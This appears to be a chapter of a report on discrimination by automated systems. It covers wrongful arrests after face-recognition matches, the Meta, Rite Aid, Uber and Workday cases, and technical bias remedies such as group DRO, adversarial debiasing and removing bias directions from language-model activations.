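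*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), by some of the same researchers, found that the system reduces the differences but raises the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people see an advertisement with a fixed budget. The settlement's terms permit this levelling down because they require similar proportions and not a minimum number of people reached in any group. They also count views instead of individuals, so showing the same woman an advertisement three times counts as much as showing it to three women.

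The settlement didn't cover Europe. The campaign group Global Witness ran job advertisements there without targeting either sex, and complained to national equality bodies when delivery followed stereotypes. In October 2025 France's Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, concluded that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements to those most likely to respond was indirect sex discrimination. It gave Meta three months to report on how it would correct this. Its recommendations are not binding, and Meta rejected the finding. The American settlement was due to expire in June 2026. To find out whether delivery is still skewed, people outside the company have to buy advertisements and repeat the experiment.

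### Missing records

Race is harder to study than sex in both fields. French law tightly restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, and the French decision concerned only sex. In Britain, the published totals for searches and possible matches on the Police National Database are not broken down by ethnicity, so nobody outside the police can calculate how often a search for a Black woman returns a candidate, or compare that rate with the laboratory's. Outsiders can't estimate the rate from the laboratory's results either, because the threshold is secret and they don't know which of the laboratory's rates to apply.

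The largest gap in the records concerns people police wrongly suspect. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to council documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. POST has since linked the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned and released after a false match. To count them, forces would have to record each search, each candidate officers pursued and the outcome. According to CaraComp's account of the inspection, forces do not always log searches. People who are questioned and then cleared may never find out that a face search led officers to them.

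## Individual cases and court rulings

A few people learned that software had misidentified or rejected them, and they sued or complained. Their cases make it possible to trace an error from the system's output, through whoever relied on it, to the harm. Judges have ruled on some of the cases, others were settled before anyone had decided the facts, and several still consist of one side's allegations. No court or regulator in these cases established whether the software used deep learning, although face-matching software of this period typically did.

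### Two arrests in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, over the 2018 theft of watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a blurry picture from the shop's security camera to his driving-licence photograph. A detective then showed a photo lineup to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She chose Williams, and he spent about thirty hours in custody.

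The contractor's choice of Williams added almost no evidence to the software's match, because both relied on the same blurry picture. Police also hadn't asked Williams where he was at the time of the theft. He had posted a video online from his car at about that time, on his way home from work.

Williams alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him. No court decided whether this was true, because the city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. The city agreed to pay $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (White, 2024).

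The police also accepted detailed rules in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), which the court can enforce until June 2028. Officers may not arrest anyone, or request a warrant, based only on a face-search match and a lineup. They need other reliable evidence, such as phone location data or DNA. Before they put someone in a lineup because of a match, they need an independent reason to suspect that person, and they may not use a photograph from the face search. The witness must have seen the crime, and nobody may tell the witness that software produced the lead.

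Two examiners and a supervisor now have to approve each match, and they must report anything that makes the picture unreliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. Police may run a face recognition search only when they are investigating serious violent crimes or the most serious kind of burglary, so a stolen watch would no longer justify one. The settlement also required an audit of arrests and warrants that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. If the auditors found no independent evidence for an arrest or warrant, the police had to notify the prosecutor.

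Porcha Woodruff's arrest in February 2023 came before these rules. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) gives an unusually complete account of it. After an armed man took his car, the victim told police that a woman he had spent time with was involved. Police found video of a woman returning his phone to a petrol station and submitted a still from it for facial recognition. The picture was not high-definition, and a hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The software returned 73 candidates. An examiner chose Woodruff from among them and two colleagues approved his choice, but the court found no evidence of how he had made it. The victim then picked an eight-year-old photograph of Woodruff from a lineup.

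Woodruff was eight months pregnant. When the investigating officer, LaShauntia Oliver, saw her at the detention centre, she realised immediately that Woodruff could not be the woman in the video. Her superiors kept Woodruff in custody anyway because the warrant was valid. Woodruff had contractions in the cell and went to hospital after her release that evening. The criminal case lasted another 19 days.

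A visit to Woodruff's home, fifteen minutes away by her lawyer's estimate, would have prevented her arrest. Two days before Oliver requested the warrant, the man police had caught driving the stolen car told them that the woman was a Facebook friend of his called Trinidad. Looking for her among his contacts would have been an obvious step.

Woodruff sued Oliver and lost in August 2025. When a magistrate has approved a warrant, an officer is generally liable only if she knowingly or recklessly misled the magistrate about something important. Judge Judith Levy found no evidence that Oliver had done this, and held that Oliver had no duty to investigate further when she knew of nothing that cleared Woodruff. Woodruff's criminal record mentioned a tattoo that Oliver had not seen on the woman in the video, but Levy considered Oliver's failure to mention this negligent at worst. She called the arrest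 "troubling for many reasons". According to Michigan Public (2025), Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

### Lookalikes in Jacksonville

Three wrongful arrests linked to face searches by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida became widely known in 2026. Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, is suing over one of them. His account, given in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), is so far only an allegation. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Face recognition software compared grainy security footage with a state database and gave Dillon a 93% similarity score. He lives more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town. A witness who had not seen the crime picked him out of a lineup, and in August 2024 police arrested him at home in front of his wife. He spent a night in jail and pledged his truck to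 raise the bond. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Dillon says the police knew of two good reasons for doubt and left both out of the warrant application. According to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, and a search of number-plate cameras had not placed Dillon's car near it. Police could have asked the restaurant's staff whether Dillon was the regular.

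A similarity score of 93% isn't the probability that two photographs show the same person, which also depends on how many other people would score as high. Florida's database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one image in a million resembled the suspect that closely, the database would contain about 38 lookalikes. Even if it also contained the suspect, an image picked at random from those 39 would have a 1 in 39 chance of being his. If he weren't in the database, every candidate would be wrong.

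The lineup then tends to repeat the software's error. The software selects an innocent person because he looks like the culprit, and officers fill the rest of the lineup with people who look like the person it selected. He is therefore likely to resemble the culprit more than the others do, so an honest witness who expects to see the culprit will tend to choose him. The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup.

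According to Biometric Update, the Florida system runs algorithms from Idemia, whose matcher had fairly even error rates in the British laboratory's tests. But those tests used sharper photographs and a far smaller database, so they offer little reassurance about a search like this one.

The case of Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, is the hardest to blame on software alone. A man in Jacksonville had unknowingly bought a stolen car, and the software matched Richardson to the seller with a score of 85%. The buyer and his brother, who had both spent about half an hour with the seller, separately picked Richardson out of a lineup. Two judges found probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. One ruled after a hearing at which Richardson had a lawyer and the buyer identified him again, the sheriff's office explains in Action News Jax's *JSO*. Richardson spent more than 50 days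 in jail and says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026 after his lawyer produced timesheets showing that he had been at work in North Carolina. Investigators might have found the same timesheets before the arrest if they had called his employer.

The sheriff's office told Action News Jax that it was wrong to assume face recognition had been "the deciding factor". This is a reasonable objection, because most investigators would trust two witnesses who had spent that long with a suspect. But nothing except the face search appears to have connected Richardson with the sale, so without it the brothers would probably never have seen his photograph. The office also described the similarity score as a "probability rating" of how alike the patterns are, which encourages the misreading Dillon complains of.

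The third man is a 38-year-old father known publicly only as Nick. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, puts his losses at $45,000 and blames faulty use of face recognition and a lack of investigative rigour. A court also temporarily separated him from his daughter. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, reports that the arrest came out of a child-sex sting and that the deputy responsible is not on a list of officers considered unreliable.

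### Can a match justify an arrest?

On 6 November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a detective in the town of Florence. Osorio alleges that the detective identified him as a cheque fraudster solely from a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Checking his whereabouts before the arrest would have prevented it. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so Osorio still has to prove that the detective had no other evidence.

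Meredith also refused, for now, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier law made clear that their conduct was illegal. In Woodruff's case, Levy had remarked that Oliver would probably have had this immunity even if the warrant had been unlawful, because nobody had cited an earlier case about reliance on face recognition. Kentucky and Michigan belong to the same federal appeals circuit, so plaintiffs in both states can now cite Meredith's ruling as such a case.

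The Kentucky ruling does not cover the more common situation, in which a witness confirms the match. The ACLU had asked Levy to rule that a false match can make a lineup unreliable, but Woodruff's lawyer declined to adopt the argument, and Levy left the question open. Neither judge decided whether anyone had suffered racial discrimination. Both cases depended on the right not to be arrested without good reason, which applies to suspects of any race. Levy described the evidence of race, gender and age bias in face recognition as even more troubling than the technology's other flaws, but that evidence did not affect the outcome.

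### A burglary in Milton Keynes

In Britain, Alvi Choudhury is bringing a claim that raises discrimination. On 7 January 2026, police arrested the 26-year-old software engineer at his parents' home in Southampton on suspicion of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city about 80 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that officers handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours, releasing him at 2 a.m. Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, had found his picture by searching the Police National Database. The facial recognition software came from Cognitec, according to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*.

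Choudhury says the man in the security footage was obviously younger and from a different Asian background, and that officers laughed at how little the two looked alike. If so, a careful look at both pictures would have prevented the arrest. Thames Valley Police apologised but denied that racial profiling had influenced them, according to the BBC's *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*.

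Alvi Choudhury's lawyers are claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of privacy, data protection and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. No court has ruled on the claim. After the laboratory's findings became public in December 2025, police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said it was "more by luck than design" that no individual was known to have suffered. Choudhury's solicitor, Gould (2026), replies in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that an individual has now been harmed.

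### Rite Aid's shops

Private companies also use face recognition against suspected thieves, and follow fewer formal procedures than the police. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using it recklessly in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The company had built a database of tens of thousands of people suspected of theft or other misconduct, often using poor pictures from security cameras or employees' phones. When the software matched a customer to someone in the database, it alerted staff, who might follow or search the customer, order them to leave, or call the police. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

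The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it or tracked false matches afterwards. Simple monitoring would have revealed a problem, because in one five-day period a single stored picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country, too many shops for one person to have visited in that time.

The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. Where the company installed the system mattered as well. About 80% of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. Shops in those other areas were therefore six times as likely to have it:

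(60 ÷ 20) ÷ (40 ÷ 80) = 6

As with the phone scans in South Wales, even a matcher with equal error rates would have exposed non-white customers to more false accusations. But the FTC relied on the law against unfair business practices rather than a discrimination statute, so it didn't need to prove a racial motive or a precise disparity. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the evidence. It agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years and to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. The company disputed the allegations and said the technology was a pilot in a limited number of shops, which it had ended more than three years earlier.

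### A courier's selfies and a student's exams

Facial-recognition software failed to recognise Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire who delivered food for Uber Eats. The company's app asked him for selfies and compared them with his profile picture using software from Microsoft. In 2021 Uber closed his account, citing repeated mismatches. He had asked for a person to check whether the photographs showed the same man.

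Manjang took Uber to an employment tribunal with support from his union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. His claims included indirect race discrimination. Uber failed to get the case dismissed early, and in March 2024 it paid him an undisclosed sum to settle. By then it had restored his account. The company maintained that its checks include human review and that automated face verification was not why he had lost access. The case settled before the full hearing, so this factual dispute remains unresolved.

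Robin Pocornie's case reached a decision. In 2020 the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam required students to take exams at home monitored by Proctorio, a program that checks webcam video for signs of cheating. Pocornie, who is Black, reported that the program repeatedly failed to detect her face and that she had to shine a lamp at herself throughout her exams. A researcher reported in 2021 that Proctorio's face detection came from OpenCV, a free software library, and that it missed more than half of the Black faces he tested. OpenCV offers both deep networks and much simpler detectors, so his report doesn't establish whether the university was using a deep network.

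Pocornie complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings on discrimination are not binding. In December 2022 the institute found that her experience, together with research showing that face detection often works worse on darker skin, was enough to presume indirect discrimination. She did not have to prove how the software worked. The university then had to show that the software had not disadvantaged her.

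In October 2023 the institute decided that the university had shown that the software did not discriminate against Pocornie. The university had found no evidence in its logs that she had more trouble getting into or staying in her exams than other students. But the institute also found that the university had discriminated against her by handling her complaint carelessly. The decision about the software covers only one student's exams, and the logs may have looked normal partly because of the lamp she shone on her face. The university would have learned far more from a simple trial with students of different skin tones before the exams.

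### Mobley v. Workday

Hiring software also raises the question of whom to sue. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, and every one rejected him. Some rejections came within minutes, and one arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday itself in a federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. The case has since grown to include claims of sex discrimination.

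The statutes Mobley relies on mostly bind employers, and Workday was not the employer for those jobs. But they define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and in July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed the case to continue on that basis. A company can count as an employer's agent if the employer gives it a task that employers traditionally did themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Lin distinguished this from selling a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by the employer's own rules, because the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. Her reasoning closes a potential gap in the law that would let a supplier design a discriminatory filter for thousands of employers without being liable to any of the applicants. She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination.

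On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward provisionally as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. At this stage a judge asks only whether the members' situations seem similar enough to consider together. Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications and had applied for different jobs with different employers. Lin thought their situations were similar enough because all their claims raised the question of whether Workday's recommendations disadvantage older people. She did not decide whether the recommendations have that effect.

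In June 2026 Lin ruled again, holding that applicants outside California could rely on the state's law because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). She also allowed a claim to proceed that the software treats employment gaps as a sign of disability, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

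Workday denies wrongdoing. It says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", not at traits such as race or age, and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. The first point doesn't rebut the claim about career gaps, because a gap can be a proxy for illness. The testing would be a better answer if the results covered the employers, jobs and thresholds that the plaintiffs faced.

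Mobley's evidence so far doesn't establish that a deep-learning system caused the rejections. A rejection at 1:50 in the morning strongly suggests that no recruiter read the application, but a simple rule could have caused it, such as one that rejects anyone without a required licence. The claims focus on Spotlight and Fetch, two features of a product called HiredScore, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). It has not been disclosed whether either feature uses a deep network. Workday's software was used to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, but that figure doesn't show how many of the rejections resulted from an AI recommendation, or whether older applicants fared worse.

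More than 15,000 people have joined the collective suing Workday. Mills reports that Workday filed a motion to decertify it on 10 November 2026 and that the hearing is due on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the members would have to sue separately. Few would, because a statistical expert can cost more than one lost job is worth, and one person's rejections are too few to show a pattern.

### The problem of proof

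Like the applicants, anyone whom software rejects or misidentifies sees only one result, while a claim of indirect discrimination depends on the results for everyone. The supplier has the scores, the employer or police force has the decisions, and sometimes nobody has recorded people's race or disability. Even a lawsuit may not uncover the missing information. Woodruff's left unexplained how 73 candidates were narrowed down to her. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 drug sale after face-recognition software returned him as a low-confidence match. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but before his trial he couldn't get enough information about the search to challenge it.

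The law partly compensates by shifting the burden of proof. In Britain and the EU, a claimant has to establish facts from which a court could infer discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none. The EU's Court of Justice has gone further when decisions are opaque. It ruled in 1989 that if workers cannot understand a pay system and show that women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In 2012 it held that an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information can help establish a presumption of discrimination. Both rulings are well suited to cases about undisclosed scoring software. American law is stricter at the start, because an applicant who claims disparate impact has to prove the disparity, and which practice caused it, before the employer must justify anything. The court can, however, order the employer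 to hand over records.

A proven disparity still leaves the question of whether it harmed this particular claimant. White people also get falsely matched, so Choudhury might have been arrested even if the software had worked equally well for everyone. Statistics can give a rough answer. The share of false candidates among Asian people that would not have occurred at the white rate is

(Asian rate − white rate) ÷ Asian rate

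In the British laboratory's tests, that share was 73% at a threshold of 0.70 and 99% at 0.80. Civil courts decide whether something is more likely than not, so a share above 50% would favour Choudhury. The share exceeds 50% whenever the Asian rate is more than double the white rate. But the laboratory's rates may not hold for the real database, and the police keep their threshold secret. His lawyers would need the court to order the police to disclose it, or to hold the secrecy against them.

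### Why the cases cannot be counted

These cases show that a wrong output can lead to someone being jailed or losing their livelihood, and they show who could have prevented it, but they can't establish how often this happens. Fifteen known arrests would be a tiny share of millions of searches but an alarming share of a few thousand arrests, and nobody has published the national totals.

The count of known cases is also certainly too low. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma wrongly arrested in June 2021, and the public didn't hear of it until April 2026. Jacksonville prosecutors said they had found two suspects who were wrongly singled out with the help of face recognition, and a few months later journalists reported on Nick. The people who come forward also tend to have unusually good evidence of innocence, such as a timesheet or an advanced pregnancy. Someone who was home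 alone at the time of the crime may have pleaded guilty or failed to convince a lawyer.

The known cases also cannot be used to measure racial disparity. Most of the people wrongly arrested in the United States are people of colour, and the largest group is Black, according to Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. This could be because the software makes more false matches for Black people, because police search for Black suspects more often, or because police hold more photographs of Black people, and all three may be true. The audit that Detroit agreed to is a better starting point for calculating a rate, because it uses the police's own log of searches and so does not depend on the person arrested having complained.

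## Experiments with technical remedies

Developers can try to reduce a system's errors by changing the examples before training, the loss function during training, or the finished system afterwards. Researchers have tested remedies at each stage, and most reduce disparities on the data they were designed for. It is much less certain that the improvement carries over to new data or that the worse-served group benefits from it.

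### More examples and better labels

If a group has too few examples, the obvious remedy is to collect more. An easier substitute is oversampling, showing the network the same few examples repeatedly. The 162,770 celebrity photographs used for training in the hair-colour experiment include only 1,387 of blond men. Showing each of these sixteen times would bring them level with the blond women, but the network could still memorise the 1,387 faces without learning what blond men have in common.

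Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, explain why memorising matters so much in deep learning. A large image network can fit its training photographs almost perfectly, so its training error is close to zero for every group. Any disparity on new photographs then comes almost entirely from variance, the extra error that arises because the network saw one particular set of examples and not another:

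difference in error between A and B ≈ |variance for A − variance for B|

Variance usually falls with more, and more varied, examples, which copying doesn't provide. The researchers therefore made new faces with an image generator. They converted real photographs into lists of numbers, picked values between those of a photograph and similar ones with the same attribute (such as glasses), and turned the results back into pictures. An adaptive version repeatedly tested the network on photographs kept out of training and made extra pictures for whichever group it did worst on.

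With 10,000 real photographs and two groups, male and not male, accuracy in the worse-served group rose only from 85.7% to 85.9%, averaged over 32 attributes. The gain was larger when the researchers used 160,000 photographs and also split each sex by whether the person had the attribute, making blond men, for example, a separate group. The worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. The accuracy figures don't show that the difference in false negative rates between the sexes grew from 23.2 to 25.0 percentage points in the two-group experiment.

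Better labels address a different fault, which is training a system to predict the wrong thing. The hospital tool that predicted spending would have stayed biased however many Black patients its developer added to the data. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the tool's maker on a new label that combined health with costs. Among 3.7 million insured patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores, and the new label cut that excess by 84%. A deep network trained on spending would need the same change. This remedy only works where the better label has been recorded, as illness is in hospitals. Employers, for example, can't use it to record how well the applicants they rejected would have worked.

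### Training against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing, which Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) described in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trains two models at once. One makes the predictions. The other, the adversary, looks at the first model's output and tries to work out the person's sex or another protected characteristic. In its simplest form, the objective for the first model is

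total loss = prediction loss − α × adversary's loss

The adversary is trained to reduce its own loss, while the first model's total loss falls as the adversary's loss rises. The developer chooses α, which sets how much accuracy to give up. If half of the people are women, an adversary that has learned nothing has a loss of 0.69. With α set to 1, a prediction loss of 0.30 and an adversary's loss of 0.40 give a total of 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. If a small change to the model raises the prediction loss to 0.35 but the adversary's loss to 0.65, the total falls to −0.30, so training will make that change.

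Zhang and colleagues tried adversarial learning on predicting income from census data and on completing analogies. According to *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022), it substantially reduced bias in the income predictions, but the method's limits remained unclear.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, gave adversarial training a much harder test. They trained 121-layer networks on 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston, using six methods, two of them adversarial. With ordinary training, the networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best adversarial models closed that gap on new X-rays from the same source, with almost no loss in overall performance.

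Zietlow and colleagues got a worse result when they tested an adversarial method on the celebrity photographs, where it lowered accuracy for both sexes. The method also depends on a capable adversary. If the adversary fails to detect a person's sex, the information may have been removed, or the adversary may be too weak to find it.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over everybody. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead chooses the network's weights to minimise the loss of the group that is doing worst:

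minimise over the weights: max(average loss in A, average loss in B)

Suppose nine in ten examples come from group A, and training could arrive at any of three networks.

| | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss | Worst group's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Network 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Network 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

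Ordinary training would select network 1, and group DRO would select network 2. A developer who wanted only equal losses would choose network 3, which is worse than network 2 for both groups.

The training program gives each group a weight and raises it while the group's loss is high, so that the group has more influence on the next adjustment to the network. The program needs a group label for each training example, but the finished network can be used without group labels.

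Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on the hair-colour task with four groups, one for each combination of sex and blond or dark hair.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.8% | 37.8% |
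| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, training stopped early | 91.8% | 88.3% |

At standard settings, group DRO did not help because the network had memorised its training photographs. Every group's training loss was already close to zero, which left nothing to rebalance. The method worked only after the researchers prevented memorisation, either by stopping training early or by penalising large weights a thousand times more strongly than usual. Which of these works depends on the network. In a language task, where a network judged whether one sentence contradicts another, a stronger penalty did not help, but stopping early let group DRO raise the worst group's accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%.

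Group DRO has produced strong results for a remedy of this kind, and Yang and colleagues later found that it too could close the gap between age groups on the Boston X-rays. However, it protects only the groups that a developer has defined and recorded. If nobody has recorded disability, the loss for disabled people can stay as high as before.

### Separate thresholds and a new last layer

Developers can repair a finished system without retraining it by giving each group its own threshold. Hardt and colleagues proposed this method to satisfy their fairness measures. In the earlier hiring example, the network missed 20% of the suitable people in group A and 40% of those in group B. The employer could keep A's threshold at 0.7 and lower B's to, say, 0.6, so that the system selects 64 of B's 80 suitable applicants instead of 48. Both groups would then have a false negative rate of 20%.

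Equalising the false positive rate as well is harder, because moving a threshold changes both error rates. The solution is two thresholds for a group. The system accepts everyone above the upper one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and chooses by lottery among those in between.

Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which did not come from a deep-learning system. They imagined a lender that profits if at least 82% of borrowers at the cut-off score avoid default, and calculated how much of the maximum profit it would keep under each rule.

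| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal false negative rates | 92.8% |
| Equal false negative and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Equalising both error rates was expensive because the scores predicted default best for white borrowers, and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy. Equalising both rates also made loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers in every group. When the lender equalises only false negative rates, it bears most of the cost of predicting badly for a minority. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage because the lender, unlike the borrower, can pay for better data.

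Using different cutoff scores for different groups raises a serious legal objection. An applicant from group A with a score of 0.65 loses an interview that an applicant from group B with the same score gets, only because of their group. That looks like direct discrimination. Since 1991, Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act has explicitly forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. EU law allows some positive action, but in 1995 the Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred equally qualified women.

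The best defence of separate thresholds is that the same score can mean different things in different groups. If 70% of people are suitable at a score of 0.7 in group A and at 0.6 in group B, separate thresholds treat people with equal prospects alike. This argument supports correcting a badly calibrated score, but not moving thresholds merely to equalise error rates. Group DRO is probably easier to defend in court, because it applies the same network and the same threshold to everybody.

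Retraining only the last layer also avoids separate thresholds. The developer freezes every other layer and refits the last one on a small set of examples with balanced groups. Sagawa and colleagues' bird photographs, for example, mostly show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Suppose the frozen layers compute one feature for the bird's feet and another for the background, each +1 for "water" and −1 for "land", and the last layer gives the feet a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 2. A waterbird photographed on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the system classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced set, the background doesn't help to predict the type of bird, so refitting shrinks its weight towards zero, and the same photograph scores about 1.

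For a yes-or-no question, retraining only the last layer changes a few thousand of the more than 20 million weights in the image network that Sagawa and colleagues used. It can help only if the frozen layers already compute something useful about the small group. If those layers never learned how a disease looks in young women, a new last layer can't add that feature. The frozen layers also keep whatever they encode about race or sex, so a later developer could use it again.

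### Instructions and preference training

An employer who uses a large language model over the internet can't change its weights, so the easiest remedy is to tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks describe two studies from 2023, by Alex Tamkin and colleagues and by Akshaj Veldanda and colleagues, in which such instructions worked well in simple tests. They then tried four instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. In the hiring tests, gaps in interview rates still appeared once the prompt included a real company's details, and they reached 15 percentage points for some combinations of model, company and instruction. An instruction's success for one employer is therefore poor evidence that it will work for another.

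The developer of a model can go further with preference training. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model that gives each answer a score r, so that

probability that people prefer answer 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. The developer then adjusts the language model's weights so that it produces answers with high scores. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and learn directly from the comparisons.)

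Preference training can only remove a bias that shows up in the raters' comparisons, which may be why it left GPT-3.5's bias against African American English almost unchanged. Showing raters matched texts in African American English and Standard American English might help. Tests of newer models, such as Törnberg's in 2026, can't isolate the effect of preference training because companies rarely release the same model with and without it.

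### Removing a direction from a network

Researchers can also edit the numbers inside a model. The idea began with word embeddings. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a "gender direction" from the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she". They then removed each neutral word's component along that direction:

new word = old word − (old word · g) × g

Here g is the gender direction, scaled to a length of 1, and the dot product measures how far the word lies along it. Afterwards, "nurse" has no component along g, so a test that measures bias by that component shows no bias.

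The repaired words still carried information about gender. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men before the repair and the 500 that had leaned most towards women. A clustering program, given no gender labels, sorted the repaired words into two groups that matched their original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the repair. In another experiment, a classifier trained on 1,000 repaired words correctly predicted the original leaning of 88.9% of 4,000 others.

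Removing one direction barely changes which words are close to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". Software that ranks CVs could learn from past decisions to mark down CVs containing this group of words, which would disadvantage women without using any explicitly female word.

Later methods can guarantee more. Karvonen and Marks describe LEACE, which makes the groups' averages identical so that no linear classifier (one that adds up weighted inputs) can recover the characteristic. The guarantee doesn't cover more flexible classifiers, such as the one Gonen and Goldberg used.

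Karvonen and Marks applied a similar edit to four open large language models. They ran the models on Tamkin's short invented scenarios, which signal race and sex through names or explicit statements, and recorded each layer's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes for each piece of text. For race, at every layer, they

- averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people;
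- subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its usual spread, and scaled the result to a length of 1, which gave a race direction u;
- found how far each group's average lies along u, and took the midpoint.

They did the same for sex. When a model later read a CV, they shifted every activation to the midpoint:

new activation = old activation − (old activation · u − midpoint) × u

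If the averages are 3 for white people and 1 for Black people, the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 1.1 moves up by 0.9, so both end up at 2. Moving every activation to zero is simpler. In early trials, this worked for two of the models but severely impaired the Gemma 3 models, the newer Google models in the test.

The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. The researchers had found the directions using explicit signals in a different set of texts, but the edit also worked on CVs that had no names and hinted at race only through membership of a college's alumni group. An earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan removed only about half of the bias in two small models and generalised poorly to other prompts.

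To check for damage, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in many subjects.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

In settings where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

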